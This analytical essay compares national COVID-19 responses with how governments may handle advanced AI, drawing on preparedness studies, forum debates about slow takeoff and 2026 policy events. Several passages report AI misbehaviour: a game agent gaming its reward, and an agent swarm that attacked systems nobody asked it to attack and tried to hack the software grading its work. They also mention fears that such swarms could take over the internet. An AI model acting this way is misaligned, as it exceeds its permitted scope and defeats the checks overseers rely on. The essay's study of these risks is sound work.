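The choice of signal affects these comparisons. Taiwan acted on Wuhan's announcement of 31 December, which every government could read. Measured from that announcement, Britain waited 83 days, compared with 18 days from its first death. But if the voluntary measures of 16 March were enough to reverse the epidemic's growth, Britain's delay after its first death was 11 days, or about four doublings.

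Seattle's executives could decide alone and acted quickly, but China's leaders and the FDA could also decide alone and acted slowly, so this power doesn't separate the fast cases from the slow ones. The disruption involved fits better, since Taiwan at first inconvenienced only a few planeloads of travellers while Britain and Italy closed much of their economies. But this is partly circular, because Britain's delay was one reason it needed such disruptive measures. American testing doesn't fit at all, because it expanded slowly even though letting more laboratories test would have disrupted the public very little.

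Preparation best explains the fast responses, because every one of them relied on something that already existed. But the right preparation is easier to recognise afterwards. The United States and Britain had also prepared, and shortly before the pandemic a panel of experts judged them better prepared than any other country.

### The countries ranked first and second

The first Global Health Security Index came out on 24 October 2019. NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) describes it as a joint project of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What a Global Health Survey Found Months Before the Coronavirus Pandemic* explains that researchers used public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries.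 The average score was 40.2 out of 100. CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* reports that the United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9.

The GHS Index's country profile *United States* gives full marks for laboratory systems and zero for exercising response plans. The country had excellent laboratories, but a realistic exercise might have shown how much they depended on a single test and on regulators' permission.

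In *Risky Business*, NTI told critics that the index's main finding was that no country was fully prepared. That is fair, but people also use rankings to decide which countries to imitate, so it matters whether the higher-ranked countries did better.

The relationship between countries' preparedness scores and their COVID-19 deaths changed over time. In major European Union countries and Britain, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that higher scores went with more deaths per person early in the pandemic. The correlation was 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher scores went with fewer deaths. Well-prepared countries may have started slowly but been better at later tasks such as vaccination. The virus may also have reached them sooner.

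Record-keeping could explain some of the early pattern. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) found that better-prepared countries recorded infections and deaths more fully, which would make them look worse in official figures. One of the researchers, Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped create the preparedness index.

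*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) largely avoided this problem by using excess deaths in 59 countries. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the relationship was weaker when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately. The index may therefore mostly measure wealth and stable institutions. The study also used the index's 2021 edition, so it isn't a clean test of what anyone could have predicted in 2019.

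Deaths are an indirect measure of whether a government acted early. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) used a measure closer to speed and found that countries with higher scores did not detect their first case sooner.

### The study of 177 countries

The broadest test of preparedness scores comes from Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*. They used estimates of infections and deaths in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, and worked in three stages:

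1. They adjusted infection rates for factors mostly outside a government's control, such as altitude, season, population density and national income. They adjusted the share of infections that were fatal for the population's age and health, among other things.
2. They compared the adjusted rates with 12 measures of preparedness, seven of health-care capacity and ten social and political conditions, taking each measure separately.
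3. They checked whether trust and corruption also went with vaccination rates and with how much people reduced their movements.

Neither preparedness scores nor health-care capacity had a meaningful relationship with the infection rate or the fatality rate. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic ranked low on these measures but kept infection and fatality rates low.

Trust predicted infections but not the fatality rate. Fewer people caught the virus in countries where more people told pollsters that "most people can be trusted". If that relationship is causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by 40.3% (range 24.3% to 51.4%), and doing the same for trust in government would have reduced them by 12.9% (range 5.7% to 17.8%).

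The 40% figure is easy to over-interpret. Distrustful countries also tend to be unequal and corrupt, and because Bollyky and colleagues tested each condition separately, the link with trust may reflect another condition. Even with both kinds of trust included, about 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained. The infection rates are also model estimates, and some are very rough. Afghanistan's is 988 infections per 1,000 people, with a range from 507 to 1,111.

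The relationship between trust and infections also held for the months before vaccines were available. But a country's total infections depend on what it did over the whole period, so the study can't show which governments acted first.

### Why capable governments may have acted later

*Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences* (Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit, 2021) measures how quickly governments in up to 31 European countries closed schools or announced a lockdown, based on the number of confirmed cases each country had at the time and the number of days since its first case.

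Governments that scored higher for effectiveness acted later, as did those that scored higher on the Global Health Security Index. An increase of one standard deviation in effectiveness, roughly the typical difference between a country and the average, was associated with almost three times as many cases when schools closed. The same increase in trust between people was associated with about 3.4 times as many. If cases double every three days, each difference amounts to a delay of about five days.

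Toshkov and colleagues suggest that high capacity gave governments false confidence, while governments with less capacity knew that their hospitals could not cope. This fits Britain, which overestimated its preparedness. Governments with a trusting public may also have expected advice to be enough, as Sweden's did.

However, countries that test more will find their first case sooner and record more cases by any given date, so both measures make a country with good testing look slow. Toshkov and colleagues adjusted for national wealth and the date of the first case and still found that more effective governments acted later, but these adjustments would not fully remove the bias from testing. *Timing, extent and outcomes of public health measures in the first wave*, which covers 50 countries, also found that richer, more democratic and more trusting countries took longer to close schools.

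Trust may therefore have delayed official measures but still reduced infections, if people in trusting countries took precautions without orders or complied more fully once orders came.

The evidence on how political systems affected the speed of response is inconsistent. Toshkov and colleagues found that federal and decentralised states were slower, but *The Effect of Health and Economic Costs on Governments' Policy Responses* found that federal states were quicker. The review *COVID-19 and democracy* describes a study of 152 countries in which democracy did not predict speed either way. There is more support for the role of costs. In the study that found federal states quicker, health-care capacity and expected economic costs together accounted for about 65% of the model's explanatory power for when governments locked down.

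### Experience of SARS

Taiwan and South Korea had both reformed their institutions after an earlier coronavirus outbreak. *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2020) tested whether such experience mattered more widely by comparing Google searches for "SARS" in late January 2020. People in the 28 countries and territories outside mainland China that had recorded SARS cases searched for the term twice as much as people in 150 others. In the ten that had recorded SARS deaths, people searched for it five times as much as people elsewhere.

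Governments showed a similar pattern. Across 142 countries, rising case numbers prompted strict measures more readily where people had died of SARS. The link between case numbers and strict measures was 65% to 195% stronger in those places, depending on the measure. The pattern also held outside Asia, so being close to China doesn't fully explain it. But only ten places had recorded SARS deaths, and they differ from other countries in many ways besides their memory of SARS.

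Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Why were some countries more successful than others in curbing early COVID-19*, found that experience of past epidemics did not guarantee success. They looked for combinations of five conditions that were associated with high or low losses of life in 80 countries up to early January 2021. No single condition was necessary for either result, and past epidemics appeared in some of the combinations for high losses. Their measure of experience was crude, because it included any country that had had a case of SARS, MERS, Zika or Ebola, even the United States and Britain. A government probably learns much less from a few imported cases than from an outbreak that closes hospitals.

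### Kulveit and Dai on whether good responses are within reach

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher with some first-hand experience of how governments make decisions, took the variation between countries' early responses as a hopeful sign that governments are not bound to fail. In an online discussion, Kulveit rated these responses from very incompetent in the United States to quite competent in Taiwan, and said that Australia, Czechia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland had also done mostly sensible things early. Kulveit estimated that the median response was one to two standard deviations away from a good one.

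If the quality of responses followed a bell curve, good responses would be uncommon but clearly possible. Among 195 countries, about 31 governments (16%) would be at least one standard deviation better than the median, and about 4 (2%) would be at least two better.

Wei Dai replied that the good responses to the virus give little hope for AI if their causes will be missing in the AI case. Dai recalled reading that experience with SARS made a big difference, and no government has been through a comparable AI disaster. Dai also thought AI was a much harder problem, so a government that handled the virus well could still fail to handle AI.

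Kulveit answered with five factors that seemed to have made the difference in 2020, and assessed how each might turn out for AI:

| Factor | Kulveit's view of it for AI |
|---|---|
| Someone who understands what to do becomes an adviser when politicians panic | Could go better than in 2020 |
| Previous experience of SARS | Irrelevant |
| How much people trust institutions compared with their neighbours' wisdom | Could go either way |
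| Raw technological capacity | Could go better than in 2020 |
| The government's ability to do many things in a short time | Could go either way |

Kulveit thought that in most situations a good adviser whom the American president followed closely could make the response moderately sane.

The evidence on SARS partly supports Dai, but SARS can't be the whole explanation. Of Kulveit's five examples besides Taiwan, only Vietnam had lost people to the disease. SARS left memories that made people pay attention in January, and it also led governments to build institutions such as Taiwan's command centre. A government can't create those memories without an outbreak, but it could build the equivalent of a command centre for AI at any time. It might not do so without being frightened first, since Taiwan and South Korea made their main reforms only after failing.

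The list of good early responses also needs some caution, because Chen and colleagues place Czechia among the countries with high losses by January 2021. Kulveit defended only the initial responses and accepted that several of the listed countries later made serious mistakes. A good first month would not be enough against a danger that lasts for years.

### How much a few cases can prove

Nine cases are too few to identify a cause. A trait that has nothing to do with speed, and has an even chance of matching the outcome in each case, would still match at least seven of the nine about 9% of the time. Someone who tried ten such traits would have about a 61% chance of finding at least one that matched that well. The match in the preparation column could be such a coincidence, although the history of what Taiwan, South Korea and the vaccine researchers actually used makes that less likely.

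The cases also include some of the most famous successes and failures of 2020, which exaggerates the contrast between them. Taiwan and South Korea show that governments can act before their own hospitals fill, and the United States shows that a country with excellent laboratories can fail to use them in time. But the cases can't show how often governments will act well, because they aren't a random sample.

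Comparing more countries adds less evidence than it seems to, because governments copied one another. Toshkov and colleagues acknowledged that they could not distinguish copied decisions from independent ones.

Kulveit also thought that the typical government responds to a new crisis by copying others. In principle, one competent government could then improve the response of many. But Taiwan's methods were public by early February, and few Western governments adopted them.

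## The argument from COVID-19 to gradual AI progress

By June 2020, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna had concluded that most countries had time to react to the virus but wasted it. People hope to have similar time to react in a gradual AI takeoff.

### Krakovna's argument

*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* is short, and its reasoning fits into four premises:

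1. A gradual takeoff has advantages over a sudden one because institutions can learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a serious problem.
2. The pandemic gave institutions the same three opportunities.
3. Most institutions did not take them.
4. The institutions that face advanced AI will be no better than those of 2020.

If all four premises are true, we shouldn't expect a gradual takeoff to go well by default, and it may not be much safer than a sudden one. Krakovna did not assert the fourth premise. The conclusion holds "unless our institutions improve".

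Krakovna pointed out that countries had dealt with SARS but failed to apply its lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Advanced AI might likewise differ from the weaker systems people had practised on. Western countries also failed to act on warning signs, although they had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing, and experts had predicted a coronavirus outbreak for years. Krakovna thought this was a bad sign for AI because the preparations were cheap and the risk was familiar, whereas the risk from AI is harder to picture.

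In March, people were still comparing the virus to flu. Anyone who wanted to act in time had to do so before most people agreed it was a serious threat, and so risked looking hysterical, while those who dismissed the danger looked prudent. Krakovna expected the same with AI, where people might keep dismissing each new advance as not being real AI until it was too late.

The third premise holds for most Western governments but not for Taiwan and South Korea. Krakovna wrote "most", so these exceptions don't refute the argument, but they bear on the fourth premise. Taiwan opened its permanent command centre less than two years after SARS, and South Korea had five years between MERS and COVID-19. A gradual takeoff might leave time for one such reform, if something frightened governments early enough. Krakovna also considered whether rapid change would replace weak institutions with stronger ones,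 but thought it might equally destroy the weak ones before stronger ones formed.

One reader objected that the virus had appeared suddenly and so resembled a fast takeoff more than a slow one. Krakovna partly agreed, and said that an early draft had compared the pandemic to a "medium" takeoff lasting months. She thought the response during 2020 was the best guide to a medium takeoff, and that countries' readiness before 2020 was the better guide to a slow one. On this view, the delay of February 2020 matters less for AI progress spread over years than the 17 years after SARS, when most governments had repeated warnings and no emergency.

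Krakovna called the essay "fairly speculative". When Wei Dai asked whether the pandemic had changed her estimate of the risk from AI, she said it had done so only slightly, because the response had been only mildly surprising. Dai was already pessimistic, and said the pandemic had mainly shown in more detail how institutions fail. Dai expected AI risk to become a partisan issue, and thought dangerous systems would easily find human allies to obstruct a response.

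In a later review of the essay, Krakovna still endorsed the comparison and added examples. Britain had put off a lockdown against the Alpha variant partly to avoid "cancelling Christmas". Countries including Canada and Britain responded to the Omicron variant with travel bans after it was already spreading at home. Governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, though the travel bans suggest that their speed improved more than their judgement. The faster reaction gave Krakovna some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least on warnings similar to ones they have seen before.

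*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a LessWrong post from towards the end of the pandemic, repeated the exercise and reached a milder conclusion. It argued that crises usually get a middling response, so people should expect neither a ban on advanced AI nor the worst outcomes, and should settle for partial solutions. A reader replied that the middling outcome might itself be human extinction. This is a good reply, because a response that is good enough for one danger can be useless against another. Societies could respond badly to COVID-19 and still survive because most people who caught it survived.

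### What Yudkowsky and Ngo each drew from 2020

In 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky in a long online conversation that Nate Soares moderated. Ngo was less pessimistic and wanted to know how Yudkowsky expected governments to react to AI.

Yudkowsky was reluctant to predict anything specific. He thought the most anyone could hope for was cooperation like that between the United States and the Soviet Union to avoid nuclear war, which included a hotline between their leaders, and he doubted that governments could still manage it. His main guess was that they would not react in advance at all, just as they had not prepared for the mortgage crisis of 2007 before borrowers defaulted. He thought any given government, such as the American or British one, would more likely than not prepare for AI no better than it had prepared for pandemics before 2020.

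He then considered what would happen if governments did react. He asked what way of thinking could have predicted that the FDA would respond to a pandemic by stopping hospitals from using their own tests. Nobody could have foreseen that exact mistake. The best rule he had found was to expect staggering incompetence, with a government "doing exactly the wrong thing, in some unpredictable specific way".

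Ngo answered that one could instead conclude from the same events that governments are very willing to restrict new technologies, at enormous cost, to avoid even a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky found this absurdly optimistic. He thought Ngo had looked for a description of a massive failure abstract enough to make success seem likely next time. Ngo replied that this wasn't his main prediction and that he was showing that Yudkowsky had picked out the pessimistic interpretation.

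Yudkowsky gave two reasons why Ngo's description did not fit. First, hospitals' in-house tests were well established, but the FDA had kept them out for fear of bad results, even though the CDC's own test was giving bad results and a much larger harm was approaching. Second, governments so wary of risky technology should have agreed on a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, and they had not.

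Ngo then turned Yudkowsky's question round and asked what could have led anyone to predict that many countries would impose such severe lockdowns. Yudkowsky replied that he had not predicted them. He had not realised that lockdowns were an option, and had expected the virus to spread through the whole population. He did not change his forecast, though, and said that real political history is far worse than what people imagine as governments handling a problem well.

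Each of them had found a fact that suited his forecast. The table adds others from the pandemic and its aftermath.

| Fact | "Governments will blunder in unpredictable ways" | "Governments will restrict risky technology at great cost" |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA kept hospitals from using their own tests | For | For |
| Many countries locked down | Against | Partly for, though they restricted people, not technology |
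| No ban on gain-of-function research by 2021 | Weakly for | Against |
| US ban on federal funding for it in 2026 | Weakly against | For, but six years late |
| Governments paid for untried mRNA vaccines | Against | Against |
| Taiwan and South Korea prepared in January | Against | Little bearing |

The FDA's rule fits Ngo's description better than Yudkowsky allowed. Hospitals' tests for this virus were new, and the FDA later found problems with many laboratories' tests, so the rule restricted a new technology to avoid a real but smaller harm. This gives little reason for optimism about AI, because the rule also did harm. A comparable rule for AI might stop outside researchers from testing models for dangerous abilities.

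The lockdowns show that frightened governments will accept huge losses. They are weaker evidence of whether governments will do so before the danger is obvious. Yudkowsky's main guess, that governments would do little in advance, describes most of the West in February 2020 quite well. His forecast that they would be bizarrely incompetent once they reacted is much less accurate. It is also hard to disprove, because he didn't specify the mistakes in advance and any blunder will seem to confirm it. But it does rule out clear successes such as the vaccine programmes.

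Yudkowsky's surprise at the lockdowns is the same error that Martin found in other pessimists, though being wrong about lockdowns does not make him wrong about AI. In a later comment, Ngo said he thought strong opposition had held back nuclear power, vaccines and genetic engineering, but that this did not tell him which technologies governments would ban. He was open to hearing an argument that COVID-19 reveals little about future opposition to AI.

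### How much the evidence should change someone's mind

Suppose someone begins 2020 unsure whether institutions are generally incompetent at handling visibly growing dangers. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, they should multiply their starting odds of incompetence by how much more likely the new evidence is if institutions are incompetent than if they are not.

1. Even odds are 1 to 1, or a 50% chance of general incompetence.
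2. Suppose a long delay is twice as likely if institutions are incompetent. After February 2020 the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%.
3. Suppose a strong late reaction is 1.5 times as likely if institutions are competent. After the lockdowns the odds are 2 to 1.5, or 57%.

On these numbers, someone who stopped watching at the end of February would have moved 17 percentage points towards pessimism, and someone who kept watching until April would have moved only 7. The starting point matters more than either observation:

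| Belief in general incompetence at the start | After the delay | After the strong late reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 25% |
| 50% | 67% | 57% |
| 80% | 89% | 84% |

An optimist and a pessimist could agree completely about what happened in 2020 and still end up almost 60 points apart, which may be why the pandemic settled so few arguments about AI.

The third step is open to challenge because a late start can itself force a strong reaction, so even incompetent institutions might well have produced one. If such a reaction were only 1.1 times as likely from competent institutions as from incompetent ones, the final figure would be about 65%. A pessimist could make the opposite mistake by counting every slow country separately. Ten delays, each twice as likely under incompetence, would give odds of 1,024 to 1 if the ten governments had decided independently, but in March 2020 they were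 copying one another.

To turn the 57% chance that institutions are generally incompetent into a chance that society will mishandle AI, we also need to know how much competence would help. Suppose incompetent institutions would waste the warnings about AI 90% of the time, and competent ones 50% of the time because the problem is so hard. The chance of wasting the warnings would then rise from 70% before the pandemic to 73% after it. Those two rates are guesses, but if even competent institutions would fail half the time, learning a little more about competence changes the forecast very little, so Krakovna's "minor update" looks about right.

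### Shumer's essay and the replies

The comparison reached a far larger audience in February 2026. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, asked readers of *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) to think back to February 2020, three weeks before the whole world changed, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. He thought AI was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. He said he no longer did the technical part of his job, because he could describe an app in plain English and come back four hours later to find it finished. He expected lawyers, accountants and other office workers to have the same experience within a few years.

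In *A.I.'s pandemic moment*, Read was surprised that the essay had drawn 75 million views, since he thought it contained almost nothing new. He suggested that the pandemic was an attractive metaphor because everyone in the discussion had lived through it. He also noted that the metaphor was fairly moderate, because the world after the pandemic was different but recognisable. People who compare AI to COVID-19 are therefore predicting upheaval, not the end of history. Krakovna, by contrast, had used the pandemic to think about a danger that humanity might not survive.

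John Coogan, a host of the technology show TBPN, replied within a day in *AI Is Not Covid*. He objected that infections follow a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off as the virus runs out of people to infect. He accepted that AI had plenty of room to grow, but expected its effects on daily life to arrive as a series of such curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. He also thought exposure to AI would be more uneven than exposure to the virus, which anyone could catch. A surgeon's patients, for example, would still want a human to operate.

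Coogan is right about the logistic curve, but knowing about it would not have helped anyone in February 2020. On that curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the epidemic has reached, so at 1% of the ceiling it is still growing at 99% of its original rate. If infections double every three days at the start, they go from 1% to 50% of the ceiling in about 20 days, so a government that waited for growth to slow visibly would have acted far too late. The first wave levelled off well before the virus ran out of people to infect, because people changed their behaviour. Coogan's point about bottlenecks is more useful, because bottlenecks could slow AI's effects long before AI reaches any natural limit.

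Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, who work on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, thought the comparison itself did harm. *Something big is happening in AI* (Chilson and Frazier, 2026), their reply to Shumer's similarly titled essay, argued that opening with a pandemic that killed millions was bound to frighten people. They thought fear was already pushing legislators to clamp down on a technology that could help almost anyone, and that Shumer was encouraging the kind of panicked behaviour that was inappropriate even in a real pandemic.

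This criticism applies more to Shumer's opening than to his advice. He told readers to pay for the best AI models, practise with them for an hour a day and build up some savings, and Chilson and Frazier also wanted more people to use AI. Their view of the pandemic is also one-sided, because it overlooks how much damage misplaced calm had done in February, even if panic led to some bad decisions in late March.

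By the autumn, other writers were using the pandemic to warn against haste. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argued that rushed regulation is bad and that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI in each field that uses it. His worry conflicts with Krakovna's less than it seems to, because starting late is one reason measures are rushed.

Bregman (2026) took the opposite side in *Yes, you should panic about AI*. He had long believed the sceptics, until he compared their record with that of people who had assumed AI would keep improving exponentially. One prominent sceptic had been wrong in 25 of 26 predictions. The record is good evidence about how fast AI improves, but someone could accept it and still disagree with Krakovna about how governments will respond.

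### Public attention and institutional action

Shumer claimed that the public was not paying attention. He wrote that the gap between what people believed about AI and what it could do was "now enormous", and that it kept them from preparing. Krakovna claimed that institutions fail to act on warnings, and her argument treats their slowness as the main danger. Shumer's essay offers no evidence for her claim, since the version in Fortune advises individuals and makes no forecast about governments. It presents slow institutions mainly as a comfort, because Shumer expected compliance rules and "institutional inertia" to slow the spread of AI in heavily regulated industries and give their workers more time.

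The complaint that people are not paying attention to AI is already less convincing than it was in February. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the reach of his post with that of earlier resignations. The table also includes Shumer's essay, and the later figure for it comes from *The AI panic ignores something important* (Olson, 2026).

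| Date | Post | Views |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike on leaving OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma on leaving Anthropic | about 1 million |
| February 2026 | Shumer on AI and office jobs | more than 80 million |
| September 2026 | Coxon on leaving Anthropic | more than 100 million |

In February, a warning about jobs reached about 80 times as many people as a warning that the world was in peril. Seven months later, a warning about human survival reached even more. Lichtenberg doubted that Coxon had a better argument than earlier critics. Public opinion had turned against data centres in the meantime, so more people were ready to listen. He also cited research on "availability cascades", in which people come to find a claim plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is weak evidence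 of who is right.

Politicians also responded quickly. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called that month for AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

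In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) took the sudden agreement on slowing down as a bad sign, arguing that rational decisions usually become impossible once everyone is talking about an issue. Krakovna, however, had counted timely agreement among the main benefits of a gradual takeoff. The pandemic gives both views some support. Western governments hurriedly copied one another once they agreed that the virus was dangerous, but they were in a hurry because they had agreed late.

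Attention to the virus did not guarantee action in 2020. Many Americans were already very concerned in late January, but most Western governments waited until March to act. The WHO's emergency declaration on 30 January did not end that delay. Similarly, Cruz's remark and a bill in preparation do not end the institutional delay over AI.

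## How AI differs from a pandemic

COVID-19 and advanced AI differ in so many ways that a critic can always find a difference that weakens the comparison. Some of these differences suggest that society will handle AI better than it handled the virus, and others suggest it will do worse. Most arguments about these differences date from 2020 to 2022, when AI was much weaker, so events since then provide a rough test of them.

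### The reaction to AI from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, and Britain set up its AI taskforce. Stronger reactions came in June 2026, when the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *'All Together Now' in AI*, a commentator's newsletter (Parekh, 2026).

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for wanting companies to improve their models more slowly. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the software that graded their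 work.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Parekh writes that within a day the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the call to slow down. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already spoken against the idea.

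Legislation has moved more slowly. By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast AI improves, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

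### How much time there is to decide

Most institutions took about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020, to act against the virus. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted in a reply to Krakovna's essay that this was too slow for COVID-19, but thought it would be more than fast enough in a gradual AI takeoff, where he expected governments to have several years.

The comparison depends on how much the danger grows during the delay. At the European rate of growth, infections can double 20 times in two months, about a millionfold increase. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's dangerous abilities double every six months. If a government took three years to act, those abilities would double six times, a 64-fold increase. They would have to double about every eight weeks to reach 20 doublings in those three years.

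Nobody knows how fast the danger from AI is growing, and the rate may change. An epidemic slows down as people become immune or cautious, whereas AI progress may speed up as AI does more of the research. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, show how quickly a particular ability can appear. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every part of it, but the leading models scored under 1%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% by November.

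One test is weak evidence about danger, and a score can jump when models gain a single missing skill. But models went from almost complete failure to a high score in eight months, and most of the SAFE AI Act would need more than twice that long to take effect. Shah may be right that a gradual takeoff would last years, but that could still leave little time for legislation.

Shah also saw a disadvantage in the slower pace, because AI might never produce the kind of crisis that makes governments decide quickly, and warning signs might lead them to act on something other than the risk of human extinction. The record so far fits this. In March 2020, Congress passed its relief act within two weeks of the declaration of a national emergency. Nearly three months after the alarm of September 2026, it had passed none of the three AI proposals.

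### What weak systems can teach

Shah also argued that the pandemic had given governments many new problems. For instance, a country short of masks can usually buy them from a country without an epidemic, but in 2020 every country had one. He expected AI to pose fewer new problems, because the causes of misalignment would stay much the same as systems became more powerful, even though the effects would change greatly. Researchers could therefore find the causes in weak systems and deal with them before strong ones arrived.

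Another forum member was surprised that anyone would expect fewer new problems from AI, which has no precedent, than from a virus. The same member pointed out that some countries had the same information as everyone else and still coped well. Krakovna thought the shortage of protective equipment had been easy to predict. Shah conceded that governments had failed even at problems they already understood, so the pandemic's novelty could not excuse them.

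That concession weakens Shah's argument about COVID-19 but not his argument about AI, which depends on how well lessons from weak systems carry over. In an early experiment, researchers trained an AI to score points in a boat-racing game, and it went in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. Shah noted that researchers could treat this as a fault in one level of one game and learn almost nothing. They could also treat it as an example of AI failing to do what people want, but then solving "the problem" would mean solving alignment itself. A useful lesson has to be broader than the first description and narrower than the second.

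Some problems might also appear only in very capable systems. One reader gave the example of an AI that values humans and then learns that the world is made of atoms, which makes it unclear what "humans" refers to in its values. Shah expected this either not to be a problem or to show up in systems less capable than people, since people have been through the same change in how they see the world.

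Amodei partly supports Shah's claim. He compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He runs a company that sells such models, so he has an interest in believing they are worth building. If he is right, researchers can learn from AI before it becomes catastrophic.

AI models may have become worth studying only shortly before they become dangerous. Shah had in mind lessons available about two years before the point of no return, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in the OpenAI incident could take over the whole internet.

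### Prevention before deployment

Shah argued that governments can't stop new viruses from arising and so have to limit the damage, whereas people can try to prevent a misaligned powerful AI system from coming into use. Krakovna answered that governments can prevent some pandemics too, by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah agreed, but doubted that they could prevent them all. He thought the fair comparison was with what societies had done about pandemics before COVID-19, and he was unsure whether they had done badly.

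Pandemic preparedness is not an encouraging precedent for AI. Before the pandemic, American voters did not reward spending on disaster preparedness, and after it Congress declined to fund the largest preparedness plan. But AI, unlike a virus, is developed through decisions that governments can control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. A company decides when to train and release a model, and a government can forbid either.

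The American government may already be using this power. VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. However, a company that can't release a model may still use it internally to develop the next one. Amodei therefore wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well as public release.

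Prevention also has to cover every developer. One reader of Krakovna's essay predicted that, two years before the decisive change, several companies would have similar technology. Some would be as careful as New Zealand was with the virus, and others could not bring themselves to slow down. This would make AI a weakest-link problem, like containing an epidemic. Shah was more hopeful. He thought people could agree not to build powerful AI if alignment proved impossible, and for that reason alone he put the chance of extinction in a gradual takeoff below 80%, and probably below 50%.

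### A danger to governments themselves

COVID-19 was bad for people and for some businesses, but it did not threaten the existence of states, and some states gained power during it. Jan Kulveit thought governments might respond better to AI because in some scenarios it would clearly endanger them too.

An episode involving encryption fits this idea. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, since the summer of 2026 about unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, though it is unclear whether they all did.

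The New York Times reported that the NSA wanted any further research to go to a small team working closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The NSA has since pushed back, saying it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

If the reports are accurate, officials acted within months, before anyone was harmed, on a danger to secrets that the government itself depends on. Most Western governments did not manage that in February 2020. The secrecy resembles Beijing's in January 2020, when officials prepared for a pandemic without telling the public. It is better justified here, because details of a weakness in encryption help attackers, but it still leaves outsiders unable to judge how well the government is overseeing AI. VandeHei compares the NSA's hidden scrutiny of unreleased models to a "secret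 regulatory regime".

A threat to states can also make them less careful. Some intelligence officials reportedly feared that China would steal AI companies' work and use it to break codes. Unlike the virus in 2020, AI can give a government an advantage over its rivals. A government that fears a rival's AI therefore has a reason to want better AI of its own, and may press its companies to work faster.

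### Why Wei Dai expected worse

Wei Dai, replying to Kulveit, listed several ways in which COVID-19 was an easier challenge than AI. One was that people find it fairly easy to picture how a virus spreads and what might stop it. Kulveit disagreed, because many people had been badly confused about exponential growth. Kulveit had helped to make an educational game about it, and some policymakers said the game finally made them understand, a year into the pandemic.

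Dai also pointed out that people had experience with earlier pandemics and closely related viruses. AI has now had some near misses, including the incident at OpenAI and less severe ones at other companies, Anthropic among them. Amodei thinks each company should act as if the worst incident had been its own, but he also says OpenAI's is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and it did little economic damage. No AI incident has yet done the kind of harm that pushed Taiwan and South Korea to reform.

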